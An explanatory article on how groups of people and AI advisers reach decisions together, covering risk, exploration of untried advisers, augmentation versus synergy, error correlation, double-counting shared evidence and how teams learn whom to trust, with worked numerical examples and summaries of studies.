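# Human–AI complementarity in group decisions under risk and exploration–exploitation trade-offs

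## The decision a group with AI advisers has to make

Human–AI group decision-making is a field of research on how several people and one or more AI systems reach a single choice together. It draws on decision theory, machine learning and social psychology, which has long compared groups with individuals. The case for such mixed groups rests on complementarity. People and AI systems have different information and strengths, so they can gain from deciding together. Whether a group achieves this gain depends on how it handles advice, which is difficult to do well even in a simple quiz.

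Four people must agree on one answer to each question. They gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 5 for a wrong one. Before answering, they may spend 2 points to see the answer of one of four AI agents, but nobody has told them how accurate the agents are. After each question, the organisers show them the correct answer.

The points here are invented, but researchers use a similar arrangement. Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making*, describe experiments in which groups of four, each member with an AI agent, answered questions on history, science and other subjects. Members first recorded their answers alone. They then saw one another's answers, talked in a chat window, and could then consult an AI agent of their choosing. The group then submitted one answer and learned the correct one. In a related experiment,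 thirty four-person teams made choices that also carried gains and losses.

Suppose the team in the quiz leans towards an answer and thinks it 60% likely to be right. Perhaps two members favour the answer while a third, who has done well on history so far, is sure of a different one. To weigh these opinions, each member has to appraise the others, or estimate how reliable they are, and the accuracy of the 60% figure depends on those appraisals.

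With a 60% chance of being right, the team gains an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points by answering. If the rules let the team pass for zero points, answering would have a higher average score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above one in three. But on any single question the team either gains 10 points or loses 5, and people who dislike losses much more than they enjoy gains may turn down a bet with a positive average outcome. Decision theorists call an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities a prospect.

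The team could also spend points on advice. If it adopts the answer of an agent that is right with probability *q*, it makes 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) − 2 points on average, or 15*q* − 7. This exceeds 4 only when *q* is above about 73%, and the team does not know *q*. So it has to decide at the same time whom to believe, whether a gamble is worth taking and whether to try an unfamiliar adviser. A team that overrates its own members will overestimate its chances, take bets it should refuse and see no reason to spend points on help.

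### Kinds of question, kinds of doubt

Quiz questions, such as whether the Danube or the Rhine is longer, are intellective, which means they have a correct answer that someone can show to the group afterwards. Judgemental questions, such as which of two paintings to hang in the hall, have no such answer. The difference is one of degree. For *The Task Space*, a catalogue of 102 tasks from research on teams, crowdworkers rated each task from 0 (entirely subjective) to 1 (demonstrable by pure logic). They separately rated whether other people would accept a correct answer once somebody had explained it. An explanation may not be enough for trivia, because a member who knows that the Danube is longer cannot prove it at the table without a map.

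Intellective questions suit experiments because a researcher can score the answers. They also allow outcome feedback, meaning that the group learns the correct answer after each decision and can revise its appraisals. A committee choosing paintings has no correct answer to learn from, so it may overrate an adviser for years.

Decisions also differ in how well the odds are known. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where somebody can measure the probabilities of the outcomes and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can. A bet on a fair roulette wheel is a risk, while opening a café in a street that has never had one is closer to uncertainty. People tend to treat the two differently even when they have no evident reason to. For example, they tend to prefer betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting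 on red from an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. An AI agent that nobody in the team has used is somewhat like the second urn, so the team may choose a familiar but mediocre adviser instead.

Statisticians divide uncertainty differently, by whether more knowledge would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as in Askarisichani and colleagues' example of a coin flip. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could in principle find out, such as whether the corner shop is open on a public holiday. Much of the uncertainty in the quiz is epistemic. After watching an agent get 160 of 200 questions right, the team can be fairly confident that the agent's accuracy is near 80%, but it still cannot tell which of the next ten questions the agent will get wrong. For practical purposes, the team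 may treat this remaining uncertainty as chance, although closer study could reduce some of it. For example, if most of the agent's mistakes turn out to be about sport, the team can ignore the agent's answers on sport.

### Trying advisers and relying on them

The team has to give something up to find out how good an agent is. Exploration is choosing an option to learn about it, and exploitation is choosing the option that looks best so far. For example, a diner explores by ordering an unfamiliar dish and exploits by ordering their usual one.

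The quiz shows when exploring is worth the points deducted for it. Suppose the team's own answers are always 60% likely to be right, and an untried agent is equally likely to be 50% or 90% accurate, for an average of 70%. After the deduction for asking, adopting the agent's answer earns 3.5 points on average, half a point less than the team earns unaided, so the team should not ask it on the last question.

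Earlier on, trying the agent can be worthwhile because the team can use the result to decide whether to consult it on later questions. If the agent gets its trial question right, the team's estimate of the agent's accuracy rises from 70% to about 76% under Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence). That is above the 73% threshold, so consulting the agent is now worth about 4.36 points a question, compared with 4 for the team's own answers. If the agent gets the question wrong, the estimate drops to about 57% and the team goes back to its own answers. The agent has a 70% chance of passing the trial, so the trial adds an average of a quarter of a point to each later question. The team recovers the half point it gives up on the trial if two questions remain afterward, and comes out ahead if three or more remain.

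This decision is hard in practice because the group gets less evidence about the AI agents than about its own members. Every member records an answer to every question, so each round tests all four people, but an agent is tested only when the group consults it. Askarisichani and colleagues liken learning which adviser to use to a multi-armed bandit, a machine learning problem in which the player sees the payoff of only the option it picked. If a team stops consulting an agent after one unlucky answer, it won't find out if that agent was the best of the four.

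### What a group gains over its members, and what it loses

All of this assumes that groups are worth forming. Suppose three people decide by majority vote, one of them is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 82% of the time, compared with 72% for the average member, because two correct votes often override one person's mistake. The vote is still much less accurate than the best member, because the other two can outvote that person when both are wrong. The three would do better to defer to their best member, if they knew who that was.

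Real groups show much the same pattern. In the main experiment of *The Task Space*, 1,231 participants worked on 20 tasks either alone or in groups of three or six. The study compared each group with the same number of people who had done the task alone. Groups outperformed a randomly chosen person from that set in 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the experimental conditions. They outperformed the best person in only 5 tasks and 26% of conditions. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best person to 60% better. Groups beat the best person at making words out of letters, beat only the randomly chosen person at assigning students to rooms, and beat neither at Whac-a-Mole.

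Beating the best person is a severe test, because the top score among six people working alone owes something to luck as well as skill, and nobody could have known for certain beforehand who would get it. Still, groups do sometimes fail to adopt a correct answer that one of their members already has. According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, groups usually perform between the level of their average member and their best on intellective tasks. The notes explain this with the rule that a group tends to accept the correct answer when at least two members arrive at it. One member with the right answer is often not enough, unless everybody recognizes the solution as correct as soon as they hear it. The wish to agree makes this worse, since a lone dissenter who is right can easily give way.

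Discussion can also produce something that no member brought to it. *Groups Really Do Make Better Decisions* (Starr, 2026) describes three experiments in which the neuroscientist Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked 900 people for numerical estimates, such as the number of steps in a monument. Groups of four that broke the question into parts (how many floors, how many steps to a floor) came closer to the truth than groups that mostly swapped first guesses. In a second experiment, groups told to use this method again did better than groups told to average their guesses. Individuals also improved with the method, but not as much as groups. The finding covers only numerical estimates, which are easy to break into parts. Still, it suggests that a group's advantage depends on how its members use one another's knowledge, and a vote makes little use of that knowledge.

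### Better than the people, or better than both

Adding an AI system raises the same issue of what to compare the group with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, in which people with AI outperform the same people without it, from human–AI synergy, in which the combination outperforms both the people alone and the AI alone. If a group of people is right 70% of the time, an AI system 85%, and the two together 80%, there is augmentation of ten percentage points but no synergy, and anyone who cared only about accuracy would use the AI alone.

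In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) use "complementary team performance" to mean synergy, a result that neither the people nor the AI could reach alone. They also point out that many studies report a gain over people without checking whether the team surpassed the AI. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. Elsewhere it is an easy standard to meet, because a strong enough AI will help almost anyone who sometimes follows its advice.

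In the 70, 85 and 80 example, suppose that out of 100 questions, the people and the AI are both right on 60, the AI alone is right on 25, the people alone are right on 10, and neither is right on 5. If the group always ends up with one of the two answers, its score depends on the 35 questions where exactly one side is right. To reach 80, it must get 20 of these right. It might take the AI's advice on 17 of the 25 questions where only the AI was right, and keep its own correct answer on only 3 of the other 10. The 7 correct answers it gave up are over-reliance, which means following an AI's advice when one's own or the group's answer was better. The 8 good pieces of advice it turned down are under-reliance. The group would have scored 85 by following the AI every time, and 95 if it had always known which side to believe.

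Combining people with AI produces synergy on some tasks and only augmentation on others. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, including two on which the AI systems were right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which is augmentation without synergy. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

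Percentages correct are easy to compare, but other experiments measure minutes, errors or marks for quality, so researchers use Hedges' g to pool the results. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two conditions' average performance in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread), corrected for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate such differences. A g of 0.5 in favour of people with AI means that they scored, on average, half a standard deviation higher than people without it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that combinations of people and generative AI scored an average of 0.53 above people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combinations scored an average of 0.35 below the better of people alone and the AI alone.

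## What people and AI systems each add to a decision

A group can gain from an AI system only if the two sometimes make different mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues trace these differences to information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. In information asymmetry, one side has evidence that the other lacks. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI system may have only the scan. In capability asymmetry, both sides have the same evidence but differ in what they can do with it. An AI system can detect faint patterns across thousands of scans, whereas people can often learn a new task from a handful of examples.

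Most real decisions involve both sources. If a radiologist and an AI system do well together, it is hard to tell whether that is because of the patient's history or because they read the scan differently. Hemmer and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, one for each source.

### Different information: valuing houses

In the experiment on information, 101 online participants estimated the listing prices of 15 houses. Everyone saw each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and 48 also saw a photograph. Each participant gave an estimate, saw the AI's estimate with a range indicating its uncertainty, and then gave a final answer. The AI was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on thousands of listings but not on their photographs.

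| Average error | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| With photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

Participants with photographs achieved human–AI synergy, since their final estimates were clearly better than both their own first estimates and the AI's. Without photographs, participants' final estimates were only slightly better than the AI's, and the difference could easily have been chance. Even with photographs, people's average error before they saw the AI's advice was about $37,000 larger than the AI's, but the photographs gave them extra information about particular houses, which was enough for them to improve on the AI's estimates.

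Hemmer and colleagues also measured how much combining human and AI estimates could improve on the AI alone. If the estimate closer to the listing price had been used for each house, the average error would have been $42,995 lower than the AI's without photographs and $61,970 lower with them. Participants achieved 34% of this possible improvement without photographs and 45% with them. So the photographs gave people more to contribute and also seem to have helped them judge when to contribute it.

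In both conditions, some of the participants' final estimates were worse than the AI's. This reduced their gains by $11,483 without photographs and $12,789 with them, leaving net gains of $2,985 and $15,071. On three of the houses, the final estimates were on average better than both the AI's and the participants' first estimates. This can happen with numerical estimates because a compromise between one that is too high and one that is too low may be closer to the true value than either.

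The result depends on the AI not having seen the photographs. Many current AI models can interpret photographs, and people would have had less to add to a model that had seen these.

### Different abilities: recognising distorted images

To study capability asymmetry, Hemmer and colleagues gave people and AI the same evidence. They asked 144 participants to sort 15 distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. For each image, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. Some worked with an ordinary image classifier and others with a "complementary" one, trained to do well on images that people find difficult. Each classifier got 4 of the 15 images wrong.

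People working alone made errors on about 30% of the images. Their error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the complementary AI. People made fewer errors with either AI than that AI made alone, but the improvement over the AI alone was about six times larger with the complementary AI, even though the two AIs were equally accurate on these images.

The difference was in which images each AI got wrong. With the ordinary AI, the person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong on about 20% of images, so choosing between them could not help. With the complementary AI, both were wrong on about 2%. People did lose some faith in the complementary AI, which failed on images they found easy, since they rejected its correct answers more often than the ordinary AI's. Even so, they achieved 89% of the possible gain from choosing between the two answers, compared with 58% with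 the ordinary AI.

The choice of images slightly favored the complementary AI. Hemmer and colleagues picked the 15 images so that the two classifiers would be equally accurate but would fail on different ones. Across the full set of test images, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the ordinary one 26.66%. Training an AI to compensate for people's weaknesses made it less accurate overall, and the experiment cannot show how much people would benefit from that trade-off on an ordinary mix of images.

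### Why unlike errors can matter more than accuracy

The images came from an earlier study, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), which shows how the similarity of errors limits what a pair can achieve. In its model, each classifier (a person or an AI) gives every possible label a hidden score for how well it seems to fit the image. The correct label tends to get a higher score than the others, and the classifier's ability, *d*, is the size of this gap relative to the random noise in the scores. The noise in two classifiers' scores may be correlated, and the correlation, ρ, is high when the same images mislead both.

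Steyvers and colleagues estimate these quantities from images whose correct labels they know. For a new image, they use Bayes' rule to find the most probable label given both classifiers' answers and confidence. AI classifiers supply a probability for every label, but people give one answer and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, so the researchers infer the hidden scores from that answer and rating.

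Under this model, two equally able classifiers together perform like a single classifier with ability

d × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

A second classifier adds nothing if its errors are perfectly correlated with the first's. If the errors are independent, the pair performs like a single classifier with 1.41 times the ability.

Suppose a person answers questions with two possible answers correctly 76% of the time, which corresponds to *d* = 1. Adding a second, equally accurate person whose errors correlate with the first person's at 0.7 raises accuracy to about 78%. Adding an equally accurate AI instead raises it to 80% if the AI's errors correlate with the person's at 0.4, and to 84% if they are independent. Even an AI that is right just 73% of the time, again with a correlation of 0.4, raises accuracy to 79%, slightly more than the second person does despite being less accurate alone.

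This last figure needs the general formula, which covers a person and an AI of different abilities. The square of the pair's combined ability is

(d_H² + d_A² − 2ρ d_H d_A) / (1 − ρ²),

where d_H is the person's ability and d_A the AI's. The mixed pair is the best choice if its combined ability exceeds that of two people and that of two AI systems. Steyvers and colleagues call this complementarity, although it is a different standard from synergy.

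A higher correlation between human and AI errors makes the mixed pair worse as long as the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker partner's ability to the stronger's. This is always true for equally able partners, but if the AI has half the person's ability, it is true only up to a correlation of 0.5. Above that, more correlation can help, because an ideal combiner could use the AI's answers to estimate the noise the two share and correct the person's judgement, though a committee is unlikely to manage this by discussion.

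Steyvers and colleagues collected nearly 29,000 classifications from 145 people and compared them with those of five image-recognition networks. Human and machine errors correlated at around 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A person paired with a less accurate network could therefore do better than two people, and a network paired with a less accurate person could do better than two networks.

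Pairing a person with a network had an advantage only when the two had fairly similar accuracy. A person paired with AlexNet, an early network that performed poorly on these images, was sometimes less accurate than two people. On the most distorted images, combining only the two answers gave the right label 63.6% of the time. Adding both sides' confidence and a correction for the labels that each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%.

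The networks in that study are now old, but a similar result holds for some language models. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether human experts and three versions of the language model Llama 2 could tell a genuine neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. The models were somewhat more accurate, but adding an expert's judgement improved every combination of models, and adding an expert to a model helped more than adding a second model.

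Again, this was because experts and models found different items difficult, and both were more often right when they were more confident. When Yáñez and colleagues left confidence out of the calculation, teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams of models. The researchers had also avoided the strongest models available, because a far superior partner leaves little for anyone else to add, so their finding applies where the gap in accuracy is modest.

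In both of these studies, a statistical procedure combined the people's answers with the AI's, and the people never saw the AI's answers. The results indicate how much a good rule for combining answers could improve on a person or an AI alone. People who weigh an AI's advice against their own judgment may gain much less.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two pieces of advice as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor reads a blood test as a sign of infection, and an AI system agrees. If the AI relied on the same blood test, its agreement adds little, but the doctor may become as confident as if two separate tests had come back positive.

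Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake cancels the benefit of good advice. They begin with the value of a signal, where a signal is any information that bears on the decision. Its value is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss of somebody who uses it perfectly:

v(S) = (lowest expected loss with no signal) − (lowest expected loss with signal S).

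This measures what an AI is worth by itself. For somebody who already has information H of their own, what counts is the marginal value of the AI's information A:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

The two values can be very different. If the AI only repeats what a doctor has already seen on an X-ray, its marginal value is close to zero, however accurate it is. The marginal value can also be far larger than the AI's value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each independently detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one result is available and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%.

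People do not use advice perfectly. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that the actual gain from consulting the AI equals its marginal value minus a penalty for using its advice badly. Consulting the AI does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

### How overlap turns good advice into harm

Suppose a valuer estimates a house's price and wants to minimize the expected squared error. The valuer and the AI each average clues from a common pool, such as the floor area, the condition of the roof and recent sales nearby. The clues are equally informative, and their errors are independent. Information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the valuer already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the valuer has eight of them, λ is 0.8.

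The model describes each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. More clues give higher precision. Let τ_0 be the precision of what the valuer knew before seeing any clues, such as typical prices in the town, and let τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the valuer's and the AI's clues. With the best use of their own information, the expected losses are

- 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the person alone, and
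- 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone.

A valuer who neglects correlation gives every source a weight in proportion to its precision, as would be right if all of them were independent. Write T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A for the total. Independent errors would then produce an expected loss of 1/T. Because some clues count twice, the valuer's errors and the AI's tend to point in the same direction, and this adds a second term:

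1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The extra term comes from the covariance between the two errors, which is λ/τ_H. The average weights these errors by τ_H/T and τ_A/T, so expanding the square gives twice the product of the weights and the covariance, or 2λτ_A/T². With no overlap, the term is zero and correlation neglect does no harm.

Let τ_0 = 1, τ_H = 4 and λ = 0.8. The valuer alone has an expected loss of 1/5, or 0.200. The table compares AI systems of three strengths. Its last column shows the expected loss for a valuer who allows for the overlap perfectly.

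| AI precision, τ_A | AI alone | Valuer with AI, neglecting correlation | Valuer with AI, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

The weakest AI leaves the valuer worse off than having no advice. Its advice would halve the loss of somebody with no clues, from 1 to 0.5, but the valuer already has most of its information, so its marginal value is only about 0.002. Double-counting the shared clues adds about 0.013 to the valuer's loss. If the AI reported only the fifth of its clues that were new, the loss would drop to 0.192, because the valuer would count nothing twice.

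With a precision of 4, the AI alone is exactly as good as the valuer alone, and the valuer with the AI does better than either alone. The AI now supplies enough new information to outweigh the double-counting. At a precision of 5, the valuer still gains from the advice but would do better to leave the decision to the AI.

The valuer has nothing to add in this last case because the AI has every clue the valuer has, plus others. The clues they share cannot exceed the clues the valuer has, so λ can be at most τ_H/τ_A. With τ_A = 5, this limit is 4/5, which is the overlap in the example. For any stronger AI, the overlap would have to be lower.

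The ideal column comes from separating the new part of the AI's information from the part the valuer could have predicted. The precision of the new part is

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H),

and an ideal user's loss is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_new). For such a user, a more precise AI always helps more, greater overlap always helps less, and greater expertise leaves less for the AI to add. The AI alone is never strictly better.

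### Low, middle and high overlap

For people who neglect correlation, Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI improves.

When λ is below one half, the AI brings more new evidence than old, and even a weak AI helps. The assisted person does better than both the person alone and the AI alone until the AI is strong enough to do best alone. In the example, with λ lowered to 0.4, the AI reaches that point at a precision of about 7.4.

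At middle levels of overlap, a weak AI does harm, a stronger one produces synergy, and a still stronger one does best alone. The AI starts to help when its precision passes (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 3 in the example. The AI alone becomes best when

2λτ_A(τ_0 + τ_A) > τ_H(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A),

which happens at a precision of about 4.36. Synergy is therefore possible only in the fairly narrow range between 3 and 4.36.

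That range disappears once the overlap λ reaches 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)), or 0.9 in the example. Above this level, the assisted person always does worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The valuer should ignore the AI while it is less precise than the valuer and let it decide once it is more precise.

Amin and colleagues expect overlap to depend mainly on the field of work. If a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share of those clues that people already have stays roughly the same. Overlap can change if the AI gains a new source of evidence, such as a camera, or if people start looking at different things.

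They also conclude that the AI alone will eventually be best if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. In their set-up, this also requires that the AI can obtain enough of the evidence. Suppose the clues available to the AI have a total precision of 4, and the valuer knows 80% of them and has others from visiting the house. The AI can then never reach a precision of 4.36, so the assisted valuer stays ahead until somebody records more of what a visit reveals.

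In Amin and colleagues' model, the AI alone can do better than a person using it only if the person double-counts evidence they share with the AI. They therefore argue that if people were trained to recognise repeated evidence, or if screens separated it from new evidence, AI would have to be more capable before it was best to let it decide alone. They also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

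The model leaves out much of what a group faces. It has only one person and one AI, and the person makes the same mistake every time without learning from experience. Members of a group also have evidence in common with one another, so they have more to count twice. The model assumes that the person knows exactly how precise both sources are, whereas in practice appraising an AI agent is a large part of the difficulty. Nobody has yet measured λ for real tasks in the way the theory requires, so the formulas are better at explaining how advice can do harm than at predicting where it will.

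### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Even somebody who reasons perfectly may not gain from using an AI if they are uncertain about its quality. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who knows how reliable their own judgement is but not how closely the AI's answers follow the truth. This position is common. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of hundreds of experiments in an afternoon and easily see how far its predictions match their own, but they have to run the experiments to find out which predictions are correct.

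The person has a range of possibilities in mind for the AI's quality. Byun and Wilder ask when there is a way of using the AI that never does worse than ignoring it anywhere in this range, and does better in at least one case. If the person knew the AI's quality exactly, almost any new information would be enough. Without that knowledge, two conditions together guarantee a gain when the goal is a low expected squared error:

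- The AI's answers have at least some minimum positive association with the truth.
- The AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, so that the AI does not tend to guess too high when the person does.

A cautious rule achieves this gain. The person starts with their own estimate, uses it to predict the AI's answer, and compares that prediction with the AI's actual answer. They then move their estimate slightly in the direction of the difference, by an amount that depends on the worst AI they consider possible.

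If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires that

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's judgements that is error).

Here δ is the smallest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's answers and the truth, and γ is the largest they consider possible between their own errors and the AI's. If δ is 0.4 and half the variation in a novice's judgements is error, the novice can safely use an AI with a γ of up to 0.2. For an expert, with only 10% of the variation due to error, the limit is 0.04. An expert therefore needs an AI whose mistakes are almost unrelated to their own, or one that is known to be much better.

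The guaranteed gain is the squared difference between the two sides of the inequality, divided by the variance of the AI's answers, so it is close to zero when the AI barely meets the condition.

Byun and Wilder prove a similar result for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to invest in a project. In their result, the person overrules their own judgement only when even a pessimistic reading of the AI's advice supports doing so. These guarantees all concern human augmentation, not synergy.

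The results so far on whether current AI systems meet the conditions are not encouraging. Byun and Wilder measured how closely the errors of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it correlated with people's errors on two sets of forecasts. The correlation was 0.96 with an ordinary prompt on ForecastBench, which has questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments.

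The very high figure may exaggerate how similarly people and AI reason, because part of every error comes from chance. For example, two forecasters who both put an event at 50% will be equally wrong whether or not it happens. Still, a group cannot gain from a second forecast that makes the same errors as its own. On ForecastBench, the cautious rule gave no measurable improvement over the best use of the human forecasts alone.

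Prompting the model to think differently from people helped only occasionally. An instruction to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.50, with almost no gain in accuracy. On the social science experiments, it lowered the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34, the only time a prompt made it negative. The contrarian forecasts there were less accurate alone than the ordinary ones (mean squared error of 0.035 versus 0.029), but combining them with human forecasts reduced the error of the best human-only prediction by about 6%, compared with about 3% for the ordinary forecasts. Since no prompt worked reliably on both sets, Byun and Wilder argue that developers should train and test models for how much they add to human judgement.

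## How a group learns whose judgement to trust

To combine advice well, a group has to know how reliable each adviser is. It can rarely look this up, so members judge one another and their AI systems, mainly by noticing which of them turn out to be right.

### Estimating accuracy from a track record

If an adviser has got seven of ten questions right, the obvious estimate of their accuracy is 70%. But by the same reasoning, an adviser who had answered a single question correctly would be 100% accurate. Statisticians avoid this problem by starting with a range of possible accuracies and adjusting it after each answer. They usually describe the range with a beta distribution, which gives each accuracy *q* a probability density proportional to

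q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1).

When *a* and *b* are both 1, all accuracies are equally likely. This uniform prior is a natural starting point for somebody who knows nothing about the adviser. Under Bayes' rule, each right answer multiplies the density by q, which adds one to *a*, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − q, which adds one to *b*. The expected accuracy is a/(a + b). Starting from this prior, seven right answers and three wrong ones give a = 8 and b = 4, for an expected accuracy of 8/12, or about 67%.

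Very different records can lead to nearly the same estimate:

| Right answers | Expected accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| 3 of 4 | 67% | 28% to 95% |
| 7 of 10 | 67% | 39% to 89% |
| 30 of 45 | 66% | 52% to 79% |

The last column shows the range that has a 95% probability of containing the adviser's true accuracy. Halving the width of this range takes roughly four times as many answers. After three right answers out of four, there is a 19% chance that the adviser is right less than half the time. After 30 right answers out of 45, the chance is about 1%.

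People seldom start with a uniform prior. Suppose somebody expects an accuracy of p_0 and holds this view as firmly as if they had already seen *S* answers. After *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, their estimate should be

(S × p_0 + c) / (S + c + f).

The uniform prior corresponds to p_0 = 0.5 and S = 2. A person who expects an AI system to be right 90% of the time, with S = 20, should still estimate its accuracy at 83% after it gets only seven of ten right. Such a strong expectation is sensible if they have used many similar systems, but if it came from an advertisement, they will have to see many mistakes before they correct it.

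### Who knows what

Most people know more about some subjects than others, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. In 1985, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who live or work together develop a transactive memory, in which each person remembers some things and whom to ask about the rest. One partner in a couple might keep track of birthdays and the other of bills.

*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), a paper on transactive memory in work with generative AI, describes the shared part of this memory as a directory of "who knows what". Members build the directory by learning one another's strengths (encoding), remember it (storage), and use it to get information from the right person (retrieval). A quiz team encodes when it notices that one member keeps getting mythology questions right, and retrieves when it asks that member the next one.

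A directory of who is best at each subject takes more evidence to build than a single overall ranking. If 45 questions cover three subjects equally, each member has a record of only 15 answers in each subject. A team may therefore learn quickly who is best overall but remain unsure who is best at, say, literature.

Teams with a better-developed transactive memory, or shared understanding of who knows what, tend to perform better, according to a 2022 review by Askarisichani and colleagues. Teams can include an AI system in this understanding too, although this may not help every team. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams with an AI diagnostic agent. Teams that treated the agent as a source of knowledge proposed more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already performing well.

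### From appraisals to influence

Appraisals affect a decision through the weight that members give to one another's opinions. Researchers record these weights in an influence matrix. Each row shows how one member divides their weight among everybody in the group, including themselves, so the row adds up to one. Here is a matrix for a group of two:

| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben |
|---|---|---|
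| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ana has more influence than Ben, and eigenvector centrality measures how much more. A person's centrality is the sum of the weights that people give them, with each weight multiplied by the giver's own centrality. For Ana and Ben, this means

- c_Ana = 0.8 c_Ana + 0.4 c_Ben
- c_Ben = 0.2 c_Ana + 0.6 c_Ben.

Both equations reduce to c_Ana = 2 c_Ben. Since centralities add up to one, Ana's is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/3.

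Centrality predicts where a discussion will end if people keep replacing their opinions with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. Suppose Ana is 90% sure of an answer and Ben is 30% sure of it. After one round they are at 78% and 54%, and over many rounds both approach 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%.

Most people do not let go of their first opinion so completely. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule allows for this by giving each person a lasting attachment to it:

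x_i(k + 1) = w_ii x_i(0) + (1 − w_ii) × Σ_j w_ij x_j(k).

Here x_i(k) is person i's opinion after k rounds, w_ij is the weight i gives to j, and the sum covers everyone in the group. The weight people give themselves, w_ii, also sets how strongly they hold on to their starting opinion, x_i(0). Under this rule, Ana ends up at about 88% and Ben at about 42%. They never agree, so they would need a vote or some other procedure to decide.

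Askarisichani and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this is the only model of opinion change whose predictions a sustained line of experiments with people has confirmed. Noah Friedkin, who helped develop the rule, co-wrote the review and worked on many of those experiments. The rule describes only how opinions move, and they can move away from the truth. If Ben is the one who knows the subject, Ana's higher centrality makes the group's judgement worse.

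### What earns a member influence

*Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether influence goes to the people who deserve it in 31 teams of four. It was one of the quiz experiments covered by the 2022 review, in which members answered alone, conferred, and then learned the correct answer. Each team answered 45 trivia questions on science, history and literature, with two minutes for each.

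After every five questions, each member divided 100 imaginary chips among the four people in the team, including themselves, to show how much each person had influenced their answers. This gave the researchers nine influence matrices for every team. They measured a member's expertise as the share of questions the member got right alone. The average was about 50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They measured confidence as the number of chips members gave themselves.

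Members with more expertise tended to gain more influence, with a correlation of 0.35 between a member's expertise and the chips they received from teammates. In one team, a member who was right 70% of the time soon became the most influential, ahead of teammates who were right 58%, 49% and 36% of the time. By the final round, in about 74% of the teams, all members agreed on who was the most influential.

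More confident members also had more influence, with a correlation of 0.22, and this held among members of equal expertise. In the researchers' regression, a member who was 20 percentage points more accurate could expect about 3.4 more chips from each teammate, and one who kept 20 more chips for themselves could expect about 2.2 more. These effects are modest, since an equal split gives everybody 25 chips. The number of chips people keep is also an indirect measure of confidence, because they may keep more when they feel sure of their answers or when they paid little attention to the chat.

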